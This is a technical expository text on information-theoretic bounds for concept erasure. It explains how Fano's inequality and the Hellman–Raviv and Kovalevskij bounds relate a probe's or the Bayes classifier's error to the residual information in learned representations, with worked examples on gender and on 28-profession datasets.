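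The table shows how little a small gain over chance guarantees. Six points of accuracy prove only a hundredth of a bit, while the four points from 95% to 99% add a fifth of a bit. If the accuracy is ½ + δ, the bound has the expansion

1 − h(½ − δ) = (2/ln 2) δ² + (4/(3 ln 2)) δ⁴ + …,

in which every term is positive. The leading term is about 2.885 δ², so near chance the bound grows with the square of the accuracy gain. Doubling the gain from 5 to 10 points raises the bound from 0.0072 to 0.029 bits, a factor of four. The leading term remains a good approximation well away from chance, giving 0.260 bits at 80% accuracy, where the exact value is 0.278.

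Another way of writing Fano's inequality explains the square. For a balanced concept with any number of classes, Sason and Verdú give the equivalent form

I(C;Z) ≥ d(e‖1 − 1/M),

where d(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the binary relative entropy, a measure of how far probability a is from b. Here it compares the probe's error with the error of blind guessing.

This form has its own short proof, which Polyanskiy and Wu use in their textbook. It compares the real pairs of label and vector with pairs whose labels have been shuffled to make them independent of the vectors. The mutual information I(C;Z) is the relative entropy between the real pairs and the shuffled pairs. By a version of the data-processing inequality, reducing each pair to whether the probe's prediction matches the label cannot increase this relative entropy. The probe is wrong with probability e on the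 real pairs, while every probe is wrong with probability 1 − 1/M on the shuffled pairs. The relative entropy between those two probabilities is therefore at most I(C;Z).

The divergence d(e‖1 − 1/M) has its minimum of zero at chance, where e = 1 − 1/M. Because the curve is smooth and therefore flat there, a small step away from chance raises the divergence roughly in proportion to the square of the step. The divergence also rises as accuracy falls below chance. A binary probe with 30% accuracy guarantees 0.119 bits, the same as one with 70%, because reversing its predictions would make it right 70% of the time. With 16 balanced classes, a probe that was always wrong would guarantee log(16/15) = 0.093 bits, because each prediction would rule out one class.

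Sampling error matters more after the conversion to bits. For the probe that classified 56% of 10,000 test examples correctly, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error is 0.448. Using this limit instead of the observed error lowers the accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it lowers the information bound by a quarter, from 0.0104 to 0.0078 bits. If the observed accuracy is below about 50.8%, the interval includes chance, and the guaranteed information is zero.

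### Low accuracy does not imply low information

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information but no upper bound. A probe with 56% accuracy on a balanced binary concept implies that Z carries at least 0.010 bits. The true amount may be much larger, even if 56% is the best accuracy any classifier could reach. For example, a representation like B might determine the class for 12% of inputs and leave both classes equally likely for the other 88%. Its best accuracy would be 0.12 + 0.44 = 56%, but it would carry 0.12 bits, nearly twelve times the lower bound.

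If 56% isn't the best possible accuracy, the gap can be even wider. In the earlier example where the concept is whether two coordinates are equal, logistic regression is 50% accurate, so Fano's bound is zero, but the vectors carry the full 1 bit. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that in practice the bound may be "a vast underestimate".

The difference between the lower bounds on information before and after erasure does not bound the amount of information removed. Suppose a gender probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 56% when a researcher deletes a direction from the vectors. The lower bound falls from 0.714 to 0.010 bits, but this does not show that the deletion removed 0.704 bits, or 99% of the information. As explained earlier, deleting one direction usually removes no information.

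The inequality does imply the contrapositive, that low information means high error. If Z carries only 0.010 bits about a balanced binary concept, no probe can be right much more than 56% of the time. Statisticians mostly use the inequality this way. Scarlett and Cevher survey its use in proving that no algorithm can solve an estimation problem with too few samples, by showing that the samples carry too little information. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models that answer questions requiring several steps. It defines β as the uncertainty about the answer given the question and its context, and concludes that errors are unavoidable unless the model's output carries at least β bits about the answer. Such arguments need an upper bound on the information that doesn't come from the error rate. An erasure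 experiment usually has no such bound, because the amount of information is the unknown quantity.

### An application to language models

Karim and colleagues use both Fano's inequality and the slack decomposition to study what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a language model fails to report a value that is present in its own prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns the word "apple" to KEY1 and then "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment. The model must then give the value of KEY1. The correct answer is equally likely to be any of about 50 single-token words, so chance accuracy is about 2%.

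The paper distinguishes available information, which is the mutual information between the correct word V and the model's final hidden state, from used information, which is the mutual information between V and the model's choice Y among the candidate words. It hypothesizes that available information is high but used information is low, meaning that the hidden state contains the answer but the model doesn't use it in its output.

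Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, chose correctly 25.5% of the time with 256 filler tokens. With M = 50, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.45 nats, or 0.64 bits, on the used information (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.443 bits). With 512 filler tokens, the accuracy was zero. The formula would then give ln(50/49) = 0.02 nats, because a choice that is always wrong still rules out one word. Karim and colleagues instead set the bound to zero whenever accuracy is below chance, which is cautious because zero is always a valid lower bound on mutual information.

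After stating the inequality, the paper says: "This bound says that high error implies low used information." This is backwards. The inequality is a lower bound on used information, so high error makes the bound small but doesn't limit the information from above. Suppose a model always answered with the word after the correct one in a fixed circular list of the 50 candidates. It would be wrong every time, but anyone with the list could recover the correct word from its answer, so the used information would be the full 5.64 bits. Fano's bound would be 0.03 bits. The paper's own decomposition attributes the other 5.61 bits to uneven confusion, since each answer leaves only one possible true word. The discussion section later correctly says that low information implies high error.

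Used information may still be low in these experiments, but because of the pattern of the errors rather than their number. Karim and colleagues attribute many of the errors to recency bias, a tendency to choose the word that appeared most recently. If the model always answered with the value of KEY2, and that value were equally likely to be any of the 49 other words, its answer would rule out only one possibility for KEY1, and the used information really would be 0.03 bits. To check this directly, a researcher would have to estimate the mutual information from a table of correct words against chosen words, but the table would have 2,500 cells, too many to fill reliably with the 800 trials in each condition.

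The direction of the bound also matters when comparing used with available information. Karim and colleagues propose the ratio of used to available information as a measure of how efficiently the model routes information to its output. They suggest lower-bounding used information with the model's accuracy and available information with a probe's. Dividing one lower bound by another gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the ratio. To show that the ratio is small, they would need an upper bound on used information.

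The probe result is stronger evidence. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the correct word from the final hidden state and tested it on trials where the model had chosen a wrong candidate. With 256 filler tokens, the probe was right on 73.9% of these trials. The hidden state therefore contained enough information to identify the correct word in most of these trials, and we can see this from the accuracy without converting it to bits.

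Fano's formula converts a probe accuracy of 73.9% into 2.32 nats, or 3.35 bits, of information about the correct word. Karim and colleagues call this figure a proxy rather than a formal bound because the formula assumes that all 50 words are equally likely, which may not be true of the trials where the model failed. If the model failed on only ten of the words, for instance, the entropy of the correct word on those trials would be at most 2.30 nats, so the information about it could not be as high as 2.32 nats.

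Their other figures limit how far this can go. The model's output was wrong on 80% of trials, and 64.1% of those errors were wrong candidates, so the probe's test covers 51.3% of all trials. Each word is correct on 2% of all trials, so it cannot be correct on more than 2/51.3 = 3.9% of the selected ones. The entropy of the correct word on those trials is therefore at least log(1/0.039) = 4.68 bits, compared with 5.64 bits for 50 equally likely words. Using 4.68 as H(C) in the general form of Fano's inequality gives

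4.68 − h(0.261) − 0.261 × log 49 = 4.68 − 0.83 − 1.47 = 2.4 bits.

About 200 test trials lie behind the 73.9%, and allowing for sampling error in that accuracy lowers the figure to about 2 bits.

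## An upper bound on residual information from the Bayes error

Low probe accuracy may suggest that an erasure method has worked, but Fano's inequality cannot turn it into a limit on the information that remains. An inequality that does set such a limit uses the Bayes error. For any number of classes, and with entropy in bits,

e* ≤ ½ H(C|Z).

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, gave a short proof, and the bound usually carries their names. ("Equivocation" is an older word for conditional entropy.) The conditional entropy is therefore at least 2e*, and subtracting it from H(C) gives

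I(C;Z) ≤ H(C) − 2e*.

For a balanced binary concept, the right-hand side is 1 − 2e*. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 40% of the time, Z carries at most 0.2 bits about the concept. The inequality can fail if a researcher replaces e* with the error of an actual probe, because that error may be higher than e*.

### Proof for two classes

Take a single vector and let p be the posterior probability of one of the two classes. The best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and the uncertainty about the class is h(p). The proof rests on a comparison of the two:

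min(p, 1 − p) ≤ ½ h(p).

Hellman and Raviv read the inequality min(p, 1 − p) ≤ ½h(p) off a graph. The left-hand side rises from 0 at p = 0 to ½ at p = ½, then falls to 0 at p = 1, linearly in both directions. The right-hand side has the same values at those three points and, because h is concave, lies on or above the straight lines between them. Averaging over all vectors turns the left-hand side into e* and the right-hand side into ½H(C|Z), which proves the bound.

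The two sides are equal only when p is 0, ½ or 1, so the bound is exact when each vector either determines the class or leaves both classes equally likely. Representation B from the first section meets this condition. Its Bayes error is 0.2, so the bound is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits, which equals its true information. Representation A has the same Bayes error and therefore the same upper bound, but it carries only 0.278 bits, which is the lower bound given by Fano's inequality.

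### Both bounds on one binary diagram

The best classifier is itself a possible probe, so Fano's inequality also holds with e* in place of e. Anyone who knew the Bayes error for a balanced binary concept could therefore place the information between two limits:

1 − h(e*) ≤ I(C;Z) ≤ 1 − 2e*.

When information is plotted against e*, the upper bound is a straight line from 1 bit at e* = 0 to zero at e* = ½. The lower bound is a curve that joins the same two points and lies below the line between them. Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, draw a similar diagram with conditional entropy instead of information. The table gives values for both bounds.

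| Bayes error e* | Best possible accuracy | Lower limit (bits) | Upper limit (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.714 | 0.900 | 0.186 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.531 | 0.800 | 0.269 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.278 | 0.600 | 0.322 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.119 | 0.400 | 0.281 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| 0.44 | 56% | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| 0.49 | 51% | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
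| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap h(e*) − 2e* has slope log((1 − e*)/e*) − 2, which is zero at e* = 0.2, where a correct guess is four times as likely as a wrong one. The gap there is log 5 − 2 = 0.322 bits, so A and B differ in residual information by as much as two representations with the same Bayes error can for such a concept.

Near chance, the upper and lower limits on residual information differ by little in bits but by a large factor. If the best accuracy is ½ + δ, the upper limit is 2δ bits and the lower limit is about 2.885 δ² bits. At 51% accuracy, even an exact Bayes error would only place the information between about 0.0003 and 0.02 bits, a nearly 70-fold range. That would be enough for most erasure claims, because the upper limit is itself low.

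### Proof for more classes

Hellman and Raviv extend the proof to any number of classes by induction. They use the grouping property of entropy, which breaks the uncertainty about a class into two stages. If two classes with probabilities a and b are merged into one, the entropy of the original distribution equals the entropy of the merged distribution plus

(a + b) h(a/(a + b)),

which is the remaining uncertainty about which of the two it was, weighted by how often the question arises.

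Suppose the bound holds for every distribution on m classes, and take a distribution on m + 1 classes. Let b be its largest probability and a any other. Merging these two classes leaves m classes, and the merged class is the most likely, so by assumption

1 − (a + b) ≤ ½ H(merged).

The two-class inequality, applied to the split between a and b, gives a/(a + b) ≤ ½ h(a/(a + b)). Multiplying by a + b turns this into

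a ≤ ½ (a + b) h(a/(a + b)).

When we add the two inequalities, a cancels on the left, leaving 1 − b, the error of the best guess among m + 1 classes. On the right, the sum is half of the full entropy by the grouping property. The bound therefore holds for m + 1 classes, and averaging over vectors completes the proof as before.

For example, a posterior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an error of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.485 bits. Merging the first two classes gives 0.8 and 0.2, with an error of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.722 bits. Splitting them again adds 0.3 to the error and 0.8 × h(0.375) = 0.764 bits to the entropy. At each stage, the error increases by at most half the increase in entropy.

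With many classes, the bound can be very loose. If a concept C has sixteen equally common classes and the Bayes error is 15/16, the posterior over classes must be uniform, so Z carries no information about C. But the bound gives only I(C;Z) ≤ 4 − 2 × 15/16 = 2.125 bits.

### A sharper bound made of line segments

A better bound replaces the single line 2e* with a chain of line segments that get steeper as the error grows. If e* is between (k − 1)/k and k/(k + 1), for a whole number k below M, then

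H(C|Z) ≥ log k + k(k + 1) log((k + 1)/k) · (e* − (k − 1)/k).

With k = 1, the right-hand side is 0 + 2 × log 2 × e* = 2e*. The Hellman–Raviv bound is therefore the first segment, and no tighter bound is possible from e* alone when e* is at most ½. The slope rises from 2 to 3.51 above ½ and to 4.98 above 2/3. In the sixteen-class example with e* = 15/16, the chain reaches log 16 = 4 bits, so the upper bound on the information is zero, as it should be.

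The derivation first finds the minimum entropy of a single posterior whose largest probability is q. The minimum occurs when as many classes as possible have probability q and one more class has the remainder. For q = 0.4, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Vajda and Zvárová, in *On Generalized Entropies, Bayesian Decisions and Statistical Diversity*, obtain this distribution from a general theorem, but the grouping property also proves it. If two classes both have probabilities strictly between 0 and q, moving probability from the smaller to the larger makes the split between them more uneven, which lowers the entropy. This can continue until one of them reaches 0 or q, and repeating the process leaves at most one class strictly between 0 and q. For example, if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, moving 0.1 from the last class to the second gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy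 falls from 1.846 to 1.522 bits.

If the largest posterior probability q fits into 1 at most k whole times, the lowest possible entropy is h(kq) + kq log k. The graph of this minimum against the error 1 − q is a series of arches with endpoints at errors 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. At these first four endpoints, the posterior is split evenly among one, two, three and four classes, and the entropy is 0, 1, log 3 and 2 bits, respectively.

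Different vectors can have different posteriors, so the second step is to average over the vectors. Sason and Verdú replace each arch with the straight line that joins its feet. Each arch is concave, so it lies above its line. The lines get steeper from left to right, so together they form a convex function. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this function is at least its value at the average error, e*, so the average entropy is also at least that value. The slope in the formula is the rise between two neighboring feet, log(k + 1) − log k, divided by the distance between them, 1/(k(k + 1)).

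The bound holds with equality only when every posterior is uniform over k or k + 1 classes. For e* = 0.6, k is 2, and a representation that attains the bound leaves two equally likely classes for 40% of inputs and three for 60%. Its conditional entropy is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.585 = 1.351 bits, compared with 1.2 bits from 2e*. If the concept is balanced, such posteriors can occur at every attainable e*, because the sets of k or k + 1 classes can vary across inputs so that all classes are equally common overall. No bound that uses only e* can therefore be sharper for a balanced concept.

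The arches are a valid lower bound on the entropy of a single distribution, but not on an average of entropies over vectors. At an error of 0.6, the arch is at 1.522 bits, but the mixture just described has a conditional entropy of 1.351 bits. Vajda and Zvárová state the arched version because they bound the entropy of a single distribution. A researcher who applied it to H(C|Z) would set the upper limit on the information too low.

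The segments give a tighter bound in the sixteen-class case from the section on nearest neighbours, where a large-sample error of 0.9 gave e* ≥ 0.75. H(C|Z) is then at least log 4 = 2 bits, so I(C;Z) is at most 2 bits, half the entropy of the classes. The simpler bound would give I(C;Z) ≤ 2.5 bits.

### Who proved what first

The least-entropy distribution appears to be the oldest part. Baladová (1966), in *Minimum of Average Conditional Entropy for Given Minimum Probability of Error*, quotes it from her own paper in the proceedings of a 1956 Prague conference, published under the name Votavová. Her 1966 paper moves from one distribution to the average over observations. It proves that the minimum conditional entropy is 2e* bits when e* is at most ½, and gives a two-class example that reaches it.

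Baladová says in a footnote that while preparing the paper for print, she discovered that V. A. Kovalevskij had solved the same problem without the restriction to e* ≤ ½. His solution appeared in a Russian volume on reading machines in 1965 and in English translation in 1968. She published her own proof because the method was different.

Several others reached the same results independently. J. T. Chu and J. C. Chueh published e* ≤ ½H(C|Z) in 1966, and Tebbe and Dwyer (1968), in *Uncertainty and the probability of error*, derived the bound made of segments. Hellman and Raviv improved a weaker two-class result by Alfréd Rényi, e* ≤ H(C|Z), by a factor of two. For more than two classes, they offered their proof by induction as an alternative to existing proofs, citing Chu and Chueh and a 1968 textbook by Robert Gallager. Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations between entropy and error probability*,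 derived the sharp bound again, and Ho and Verdú later covered concepts with infinitely many classes.

Hu and Xing write that researchers disagree about who came first, citing Golić's *Comment on "Relations between entropy and error probability"* (1999). Vajda and Zvárová say that Kovalevskij was "probably the first". Baladová's footnote supports this for the bound on conditional entropy, since she had good reason to claim the result herself. Her conference paper seems to be the earlier source for the single-distribution bound, which later authors also credit to Kovalevskij.

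### Why a probe's error cannot replace the Bayes error

Erasure experiments report the error e of a probe, which is at least the Bayes error e*. Replacing e* with e in the bound gives H(C) − 2e, which is at most H(C) − 2e* and can fall below the true information.

The earlier example, where the concept is whether two coordinates are equal, shows how badly this can go wrong. Logistic regression has 50% accuracy, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 bits. The best straight line has 75% accuracy, which gives 0.5 bits. The vectors actually carry the full 1 bit, because multiplying the two coordinates classifies every vector correctly.

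The substitution can still produce a correct bound. In the three-vector example, the conditional entropy is 0.575 bits, so H(C) − 2e is a correct upper bound for any probe with an error of at most half that, about 0.288. The best probe has an error of 0.18 and gives a bound of 0.64 bits, above the true 0.425. The probe that assigns "woman" to every biography has an error of 0.5 and gives a bound of zero, which is too low. A researcher cannot tell whether a probe's error is small enough without knowing the conditional entropy, which the calculation was supposed to bound. Hu and Xing note the same problem in their diagram, where a classifier that performs worse than the Bayes rule can have an error above Kovalevskij's limit.

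A poor probe loosens the lower bound on information from Fano's inequality, but the bound remains valid. Using that probe's error in place of the Bayes error lowers the supposed upper bound, so an erasure method appears more effective when the probe is trained less well.

Using a probe's error rate e in place of the Bayes error makes the upper bound invalid, but the mistake can't be detected from the resulting numbers alone. For a balanced binary concept, 1 − 2e is at least as large as Fano's 1 − h(e) when e is at most ½, so the two always form a plausible interval. A probe with 56% accuracy would give 0.010 to 0.12 bits, but only the lower end is justified. If someone later trained a probe with 75% accuracy on the same vectors, Fano's inequality would guarantee at least 0.189 bits, which is more than the supposed upper limit of 0.12.

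A related mistake is to treat a bound on the information in the probe's output as a bound on the information in Z. Hu and Xing derive a curve that they describe as generally tighter than Kovalevskij's bound for two classes, but their calculation conditions on the predicted class, which has only two values. For a balanced concept and an error of 0.2, the curve limits the information in the prediction to 0.396 bits. Representation B has this Bayes error but carries 0.6 bits, because its vectors also show which predictions are reliable.

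### A valid calculation

To get a true upper limit, a researcher must put in a number that is no higher than e*. Take e* ≥ 0.4 as given for a balanced binary concept, as it would be if the large-sample nearest-neighbour error were 0.48. Then

H(C|Z) ≥ 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 bits

I(C;Z) ≤ 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits.

If the concept is gender, a representation that reached this limit would determine it for one biography in five and leave the others at even odds. The conclusion depends on the following assumptions:

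- The two classes are equally common in the population that the claim describes, so H(C) is 1 bit.
- No classifier of any kind can have an error below 0.4 on these vectors, however much data or computing power it has. The failure of every probe in an experiment does not establish this.
- The figure of 0.4 applies to the vectors after erasure, and to the same population as the claim.
- An adversary sees one such vector and nothing else that bears on the person's gender. Several vectors from the same person could together carry more than 0.2 bits.

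The calculation assumes nothing about the number of dimensions or the shape of the posteriors. Only the second condition is hard to meet. If the 0.4 comes from nearest neighbours, allowing for sampling error on 10,000 test examples lowers it to 0.37, as before, and raises the upper bound on the information from 0.20 to 0.26 bits.

A researcher who trusts the nearest-neighbour figure can do better by skipping the Bayes error. For two classes, the limiting error of the rule is the average of 2p(1 − p), and h(p) is never below 4p(1 − p). The conditional entropy is therefore at least twice the nearest-neighbour error, and

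I(C;Z) ≤ 1 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.04 bits.

This limit is a fifth of the previous one, from the same measurement. The longer route gives a much looser limit because the worst cases for its two steps are different representations. A nearest-neighbour error of 0.48 allows a Bayes error as low as 0.4 only if the posterior is 0.6 to 0.4 at every vector, as in a noisier version of A. Such a representation carries 0.029 bits. Reaching 0.2 bits with a Bayes error of 0.4 requires a representation like B, whose nearest-neighbour error would be 0.40. If the training set is too small, an inflated nearest-neighbour error makes both limits too low.

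## How the bounds widen when a concept has many classes

For a balanced binary concept, knowing the Bayes error determines the residual information to within 0.322 bits. With 28 equally common classes, the range of possible values can be as wide as 2.5 bits.

Take M equally common classes, so that H(C) = log M. Write s(e*) for the chain of line segments that gives the lowest possible conditional entropy. It equals 2e* for errors up to ½, and log k when the error is (k − 1)/k. The information then lies between two limits:

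log M − h(e*) − e* log(M − 1) ≤ I(C;Z) ≤ log M − s(e*).

The distance between the upper and lower limits is h(e*) + e* log(M − 1) − s(e*), where only the second term depends on M. If M is large, doubling it at a fixed error raises the upper limit by 1 bit and the lower limit by about 1 − e* bits, so the interval widens by about e* bits. The table gives both limits in bits.

| Bayes error e* | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 28 | M = 100 |
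|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 2.54 to 3.12 | 3.86 to 4.61 | 5.51 to 6.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.40 | 1.49 to 2.72 | 2.50 to 4.21 | 3.77 to 6.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 to 2.32 | 1.43 to 3.81 | 2.33 to 5.64 |
| 0.7 | impossible | 0.22 to 1.57 | 0.60 to 3.06 | 1.12 to 4.89 |
| 0.9 | impossible | 0 | 0.06 to 1.49 | 0.21 to 3.32 |

As before, a probe's error can replace e* only in the lower limits.

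### Twenty-eight equally common professions

Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, has 28 professions. Some are much more common than others, but if we assume they are equally common, H(C) = log 28 = 4.81 bits. An error near 0.3 is realistic for such a concept, since Simai and colleagues could still predict profession in this dataset with an accuracy of 73.3% to 75.4% after erasing gender.

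At a Bayes error of 0.3, the limits are

4.81 − h(0.3) − 0.3 × log 27 = 4.81 − 0.88 − 1.43 = 2.50 bits

4.81 − 2 × 0.3 = 4.21 bits.

At the lower limit, the representation gives one profession a probability of 70% for each person and each of the other 27 a probability of 1.1%. At the upper limit, it determines the profession for 40% of people and leaves two equally likely professions for the other 60%. The representation therefore contains between 52% and 88% of the information needed to determine profession.

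At a Bayes error of 0.9, the limits are

4.81 − h(0.9) − 0.9 × log 27 = 4.81 − 0.47 − 4.28 = 0.06 bits

4.81 − log 10 = 1.49 bits.

The upper limit is now 25 times the lower one. Measured in bits, the interval is widest, from 0.72 to 3.22, when the best classifier is right one time in three.

### Two representations with 10% accuracy

The interval runs from 0.06 to 1.49 bits, with a different representation at each end. In the spread representation, at the low end, one profession has a probability of 10% and the other 27 share the remaining 90% equally, at 3.3% each. In the shortlist representation, at the high end, every vector narrows the profession to ten equally likely candidates, which vary from vector to vector so that all 28 professions remain equally common overall. The best guess is right 10% of the time in both cases, but the shortlist rules out 18 professions for every person.

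Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik (2018), in *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information*, describe a two-step procedure that turns one into the other. The first step replaces each posterior with a mixture of flat posteriors, each of which makes its remaining candidates equally likely. Applying this step to the spread representation produces vectors that identify the profession for one person in fifteen and carry no information about anyone else's. The accuracy is still 1/15 + (14/15)(1/28) = 10%, but the information rises from 0.06 to 0.32 bits.

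The second step evens out the lengths of the lists by moving candidates from the lists of 28 to the lists of one until every list has ten, which raises the information to 1.49 bits. This step accounts for most of the extra width for many-class concepts. It is impossible with two classes, because a list can only have one or two candidates. Neither step changes how often each prediction occurs with each true class, so even a full table of the probe's mistakes may not be enough to distinguish a spread representation from a shortlist.

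An erasure method that lowers a profession probe's accuracy from 80% to 10%, close to the 3.6% expected from blind guessing, could still leave an adversary with a shortlist of ten professions. The adversary would need only a little outside knowledge, such as where the person works, to narrow the list further. If all ten are medical professions, the adversary already knows that the person works in medicine.

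Longer shortlists are even harder to notice. A shortlist of twenty classes gives an accuracy of 5%, only 1.4 percentage points above chance, but carries log(28/20) = 0.49 bits. Avitan and colleagues score erasure by the difference between a probe's accuracy and the majority-vote baseline. For a balanced binary concept, a best accuracy 1.4 points above that baseline allows at most 0.03 bits. The same score can therefore be consistent with 17 times as much information when the concept has 28 classes.

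Neuroscientists have encountered this problem when decoding brain and muscle activity. *A methodology for assessing the effect of correlations among muscle synergy activations* warns that even an optimal decoder's percentage of correct predictions can miss information, because muscle activity may show that some tasks are "utterly unlikely" without identifying the right one.

*Unveiling the metric structure of internal representations of space* (Stella, Cerasti and Treves, 2013) discusses an index of where a decoder lies between two extremes. The lower extreme is Fano's bound, and the upper is log M plus the logarithm of the accuracy, where M is the number of classes. This upper formula equals the exact limit when the accuracy is 1/k for a whole number k, and is slightly too high otherwise. For 28 classes and 70% accuracy, the formula gives 4.29 bits, while the exact limit is 4.21 bits.

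They adapted the idea to a simulated rat in a square box divided into 64 locations, decoding its position from a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory. Essentially all of the errors fell on particular locations, much as they would with a shortlist, rather than at random over the box. This is only a simulation, but it shows that a network can produce such a pattern without being designed to.

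### The log(M − 1) term

The lower limit is far below the upper one largely because Fano's inequality allows log(M − 1) bits of uncertainty for every error. For 28 professions, that is 4.75 bits per error, even if the probe never confuses most of them.

A researcher who knows roughly where the errors fall can reduce this allowance. Suppose the 28 professions belong to seven fields of four. A probe names the right profession 70% of the time, another profession in the right field 25% of the time, and one in the wrong field 5% of the time. Someone who knows the prediction could first ask which of these three cases holds, and then which profession it is. In the second case three professions are possible, and in the third case 24. The conditional entropy is therefore at most

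H(0.7, 0.25, 0.05) + 0.25 log 3 + 0.05 log 24 ≈ 1.70 bits,

where the first term is the entropy of the three-way split. The representation must carry at least 3.11 bits, compared with 2.50 from the error rate alone. Sason and Verdú prove a general inequality for classes sorted into groups, of which this is a special case. The calculation doesn't require that the probe never confuses professions in different fields, only an estimate of how often it does.

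Rare classes make the problem worse. Suppose the 28 professions cover 99% of biographies, and the other 1% are divided equally among a thousand rare professions. The entropy rises only from 4.81 to 4.94 bits, but log(M − 1) rises from 4.75 to 10.00. At an error of 0.3, Fano's bound falls from 2.50 to 1.06 bits, although 99% of the biographies are the same as before.

Polyanskiy and Wu give a version of the inequality that avoids this because it doesn't depend on the number of classes:

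I(C;Z) ≥ (1 − e) log(1/p_max) − h(e).

In this example the largest class has a share of 3.54%, so the bound is 0.7 × 4.82 − 0.88 = 2.49 bits. For the original 28 professions the bound would be 2.48 bits, almost as high as Fano's 2.50.

### Merging classes

Another remedy is to merge the thousand rare professions into a single "other" class. The concept then has 29 classes and an entropy of 4.84 bits. Any prediction that was right before merging is still right afterwards, so the error is at most 0.3. Fano's inequality then guarantees at least 2.52 bits of information about the merged concept.

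Those 2.52 bits are also a lower bound on the information Z carries about the original 1,028 professions. The merged label is a function of the original one, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot share more information with Z than the original does. The same argument covers any coarser concept, such as field instead of profession, so a researcher can test the coarse version and report its lower bound for the fine version too.

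Merging classes helps most when the probe confuses classes within a group. Suppose the 28 professions form 14 pairs, and every vector identifies the pair but leaves a 70/30 split within it. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 2.50 bits for the professions. For the pairs, accuracy is 100%, so the bound is log 14 = 3.81 bits. The chain rule lets us add the information about which member of the pair is correct, which is at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy on a balanced binary choice. The total of 3.93 bits equals the true information.

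If the errors are instead spread evenly over all professions, merging arbitrary pairs raises the accuracy only from 70% to 71.1%, and the bound falls from 2.50 to 1.87 bits. The researcher may use the larger bound, provided they chose the grouping before looking at the test results or corrected for trying several groupings.

Probes trained on coarse labels can also detect a shortlist. Suppose the 28 professions are arranged in a circle, every shortlist consists of ten neighbours, and a probe predicts only which half of the circle, 14 professions each, contains the correct one. The best such probe is right 82% of the time, which guarantees 0.32 bits, five times the 0.06 bits guaranteed by the original accuracy of 10%. In the spread representation, the best probe for the half would be right only 53% of the time.

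Training a probe directly on the coarse label is better than converting a profession probe's predictions. All ten candidates are equally likely, so a profession probe can always predict the first one clockwise without losing accuracy. Converting those predictions into halves would give 68% accuracy, compared with 82% for a probe trained on the halves directly.

The result also depends on how the professions are grouped. If we number them around the circle and merge them into odd and even, every shortlist contains five of each. No probe for odd versus even could beat 50%, and the information about the merged label would be zero, although the vectors still carry 1.49 bits about profession. An upper limit for a coarse concept is therefore not an upper limit for the fine one. Completely erasing profession also erases a merged label such as "medical or not", but erasing the merged label does not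 erase profession.

Accuracies for different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, note that high accuracy is relatively easy to reach with a coarse partition. They mention a formula from an earlier meta-analysis of brain-decoding studies, which divides the gain over chance accuracy by chance accuracy, and object that no theory justifies it. By this formula, 10% accuracy on 28 classes scores 1.8, while perfect accuracy on two classes scores only 1. Yet the perfect binary result guarantees 1 bit of information, while the 28-class result may guarantee only 0.06 bits. A test with k classes can't establish more than log₂ k bits, so splitting professions into two halves can establish at most 1 bit.

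*Information-theoretic Classification Accuracy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a criterion for deciding which classes to merge. Merging classes raises accuracy even for random predictions, and merging them all into one makes it 100%. The criterion multiplies the accuracy on each class by that class's contribution to the entropy, −p log p, and adds up the results. It is zero when only one class remains.

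This score is useful for choosing among the possible groupings of classes, which number about 6 × 10²¹ for 28 unordered classes, but it does not measure information. Random guessing uses no information from the vectors, yet it scores 0.17 bits on 28 equally likely classes and 0.5 bits on two. After choosing a grouping, a researcher still needs Fano's inequality to calculate the bound.

### When the interval is narrow enough

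The interval is narrow when the error is close to zero. If the best classifier for 28 equally common professions is wrong 1% of the time, the vectors carry between 4.68 and 4.79 bits of information about profession. This is precise enough to show that erasing one concept has preserved another. Showing this requires only the lower limit, which an ordinary probe can provide.

Near chance, the upper limit matters most, and it is low only in a very small range of accuracies. To keep the information below 0.1 bits with M classes, the best accuracy must be below roughly 1.07/M. For 28 classes, this threshold is 3.83%, a quarter of a percentage point above chance. For two classes, the exact threshold is 55%, five points above chance.

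Sampling error alone can exceed a quarter of a percentage point. If the best possible classifier for 28 classes scored exactly at chance (3.57%) on 10,000 test examples, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its accuracy would be 3.89%, which allows up to 0.12 bits of residual information. Showing that less than 0.1 bits remain would require a larger test set, as well as evidence that no classifier could do better.

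Between these extremes, accuracy alone leaves a wide range of possible values. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) derives bounds on the information estimated from a probe's cross-entropy when only its accuracy is known. The bounds depend on the smallest probability the probe gives to a true class. If this is 0.001, a probe with 70% accuracy on 28 equally frequent classes could have an estimate anywhere from −1.55 to 4.51 bits. The paper nevertheless suggests that accuracy is a good substitute for mutual information in practice, and that the two would be unlikely to diverge widely in real data.

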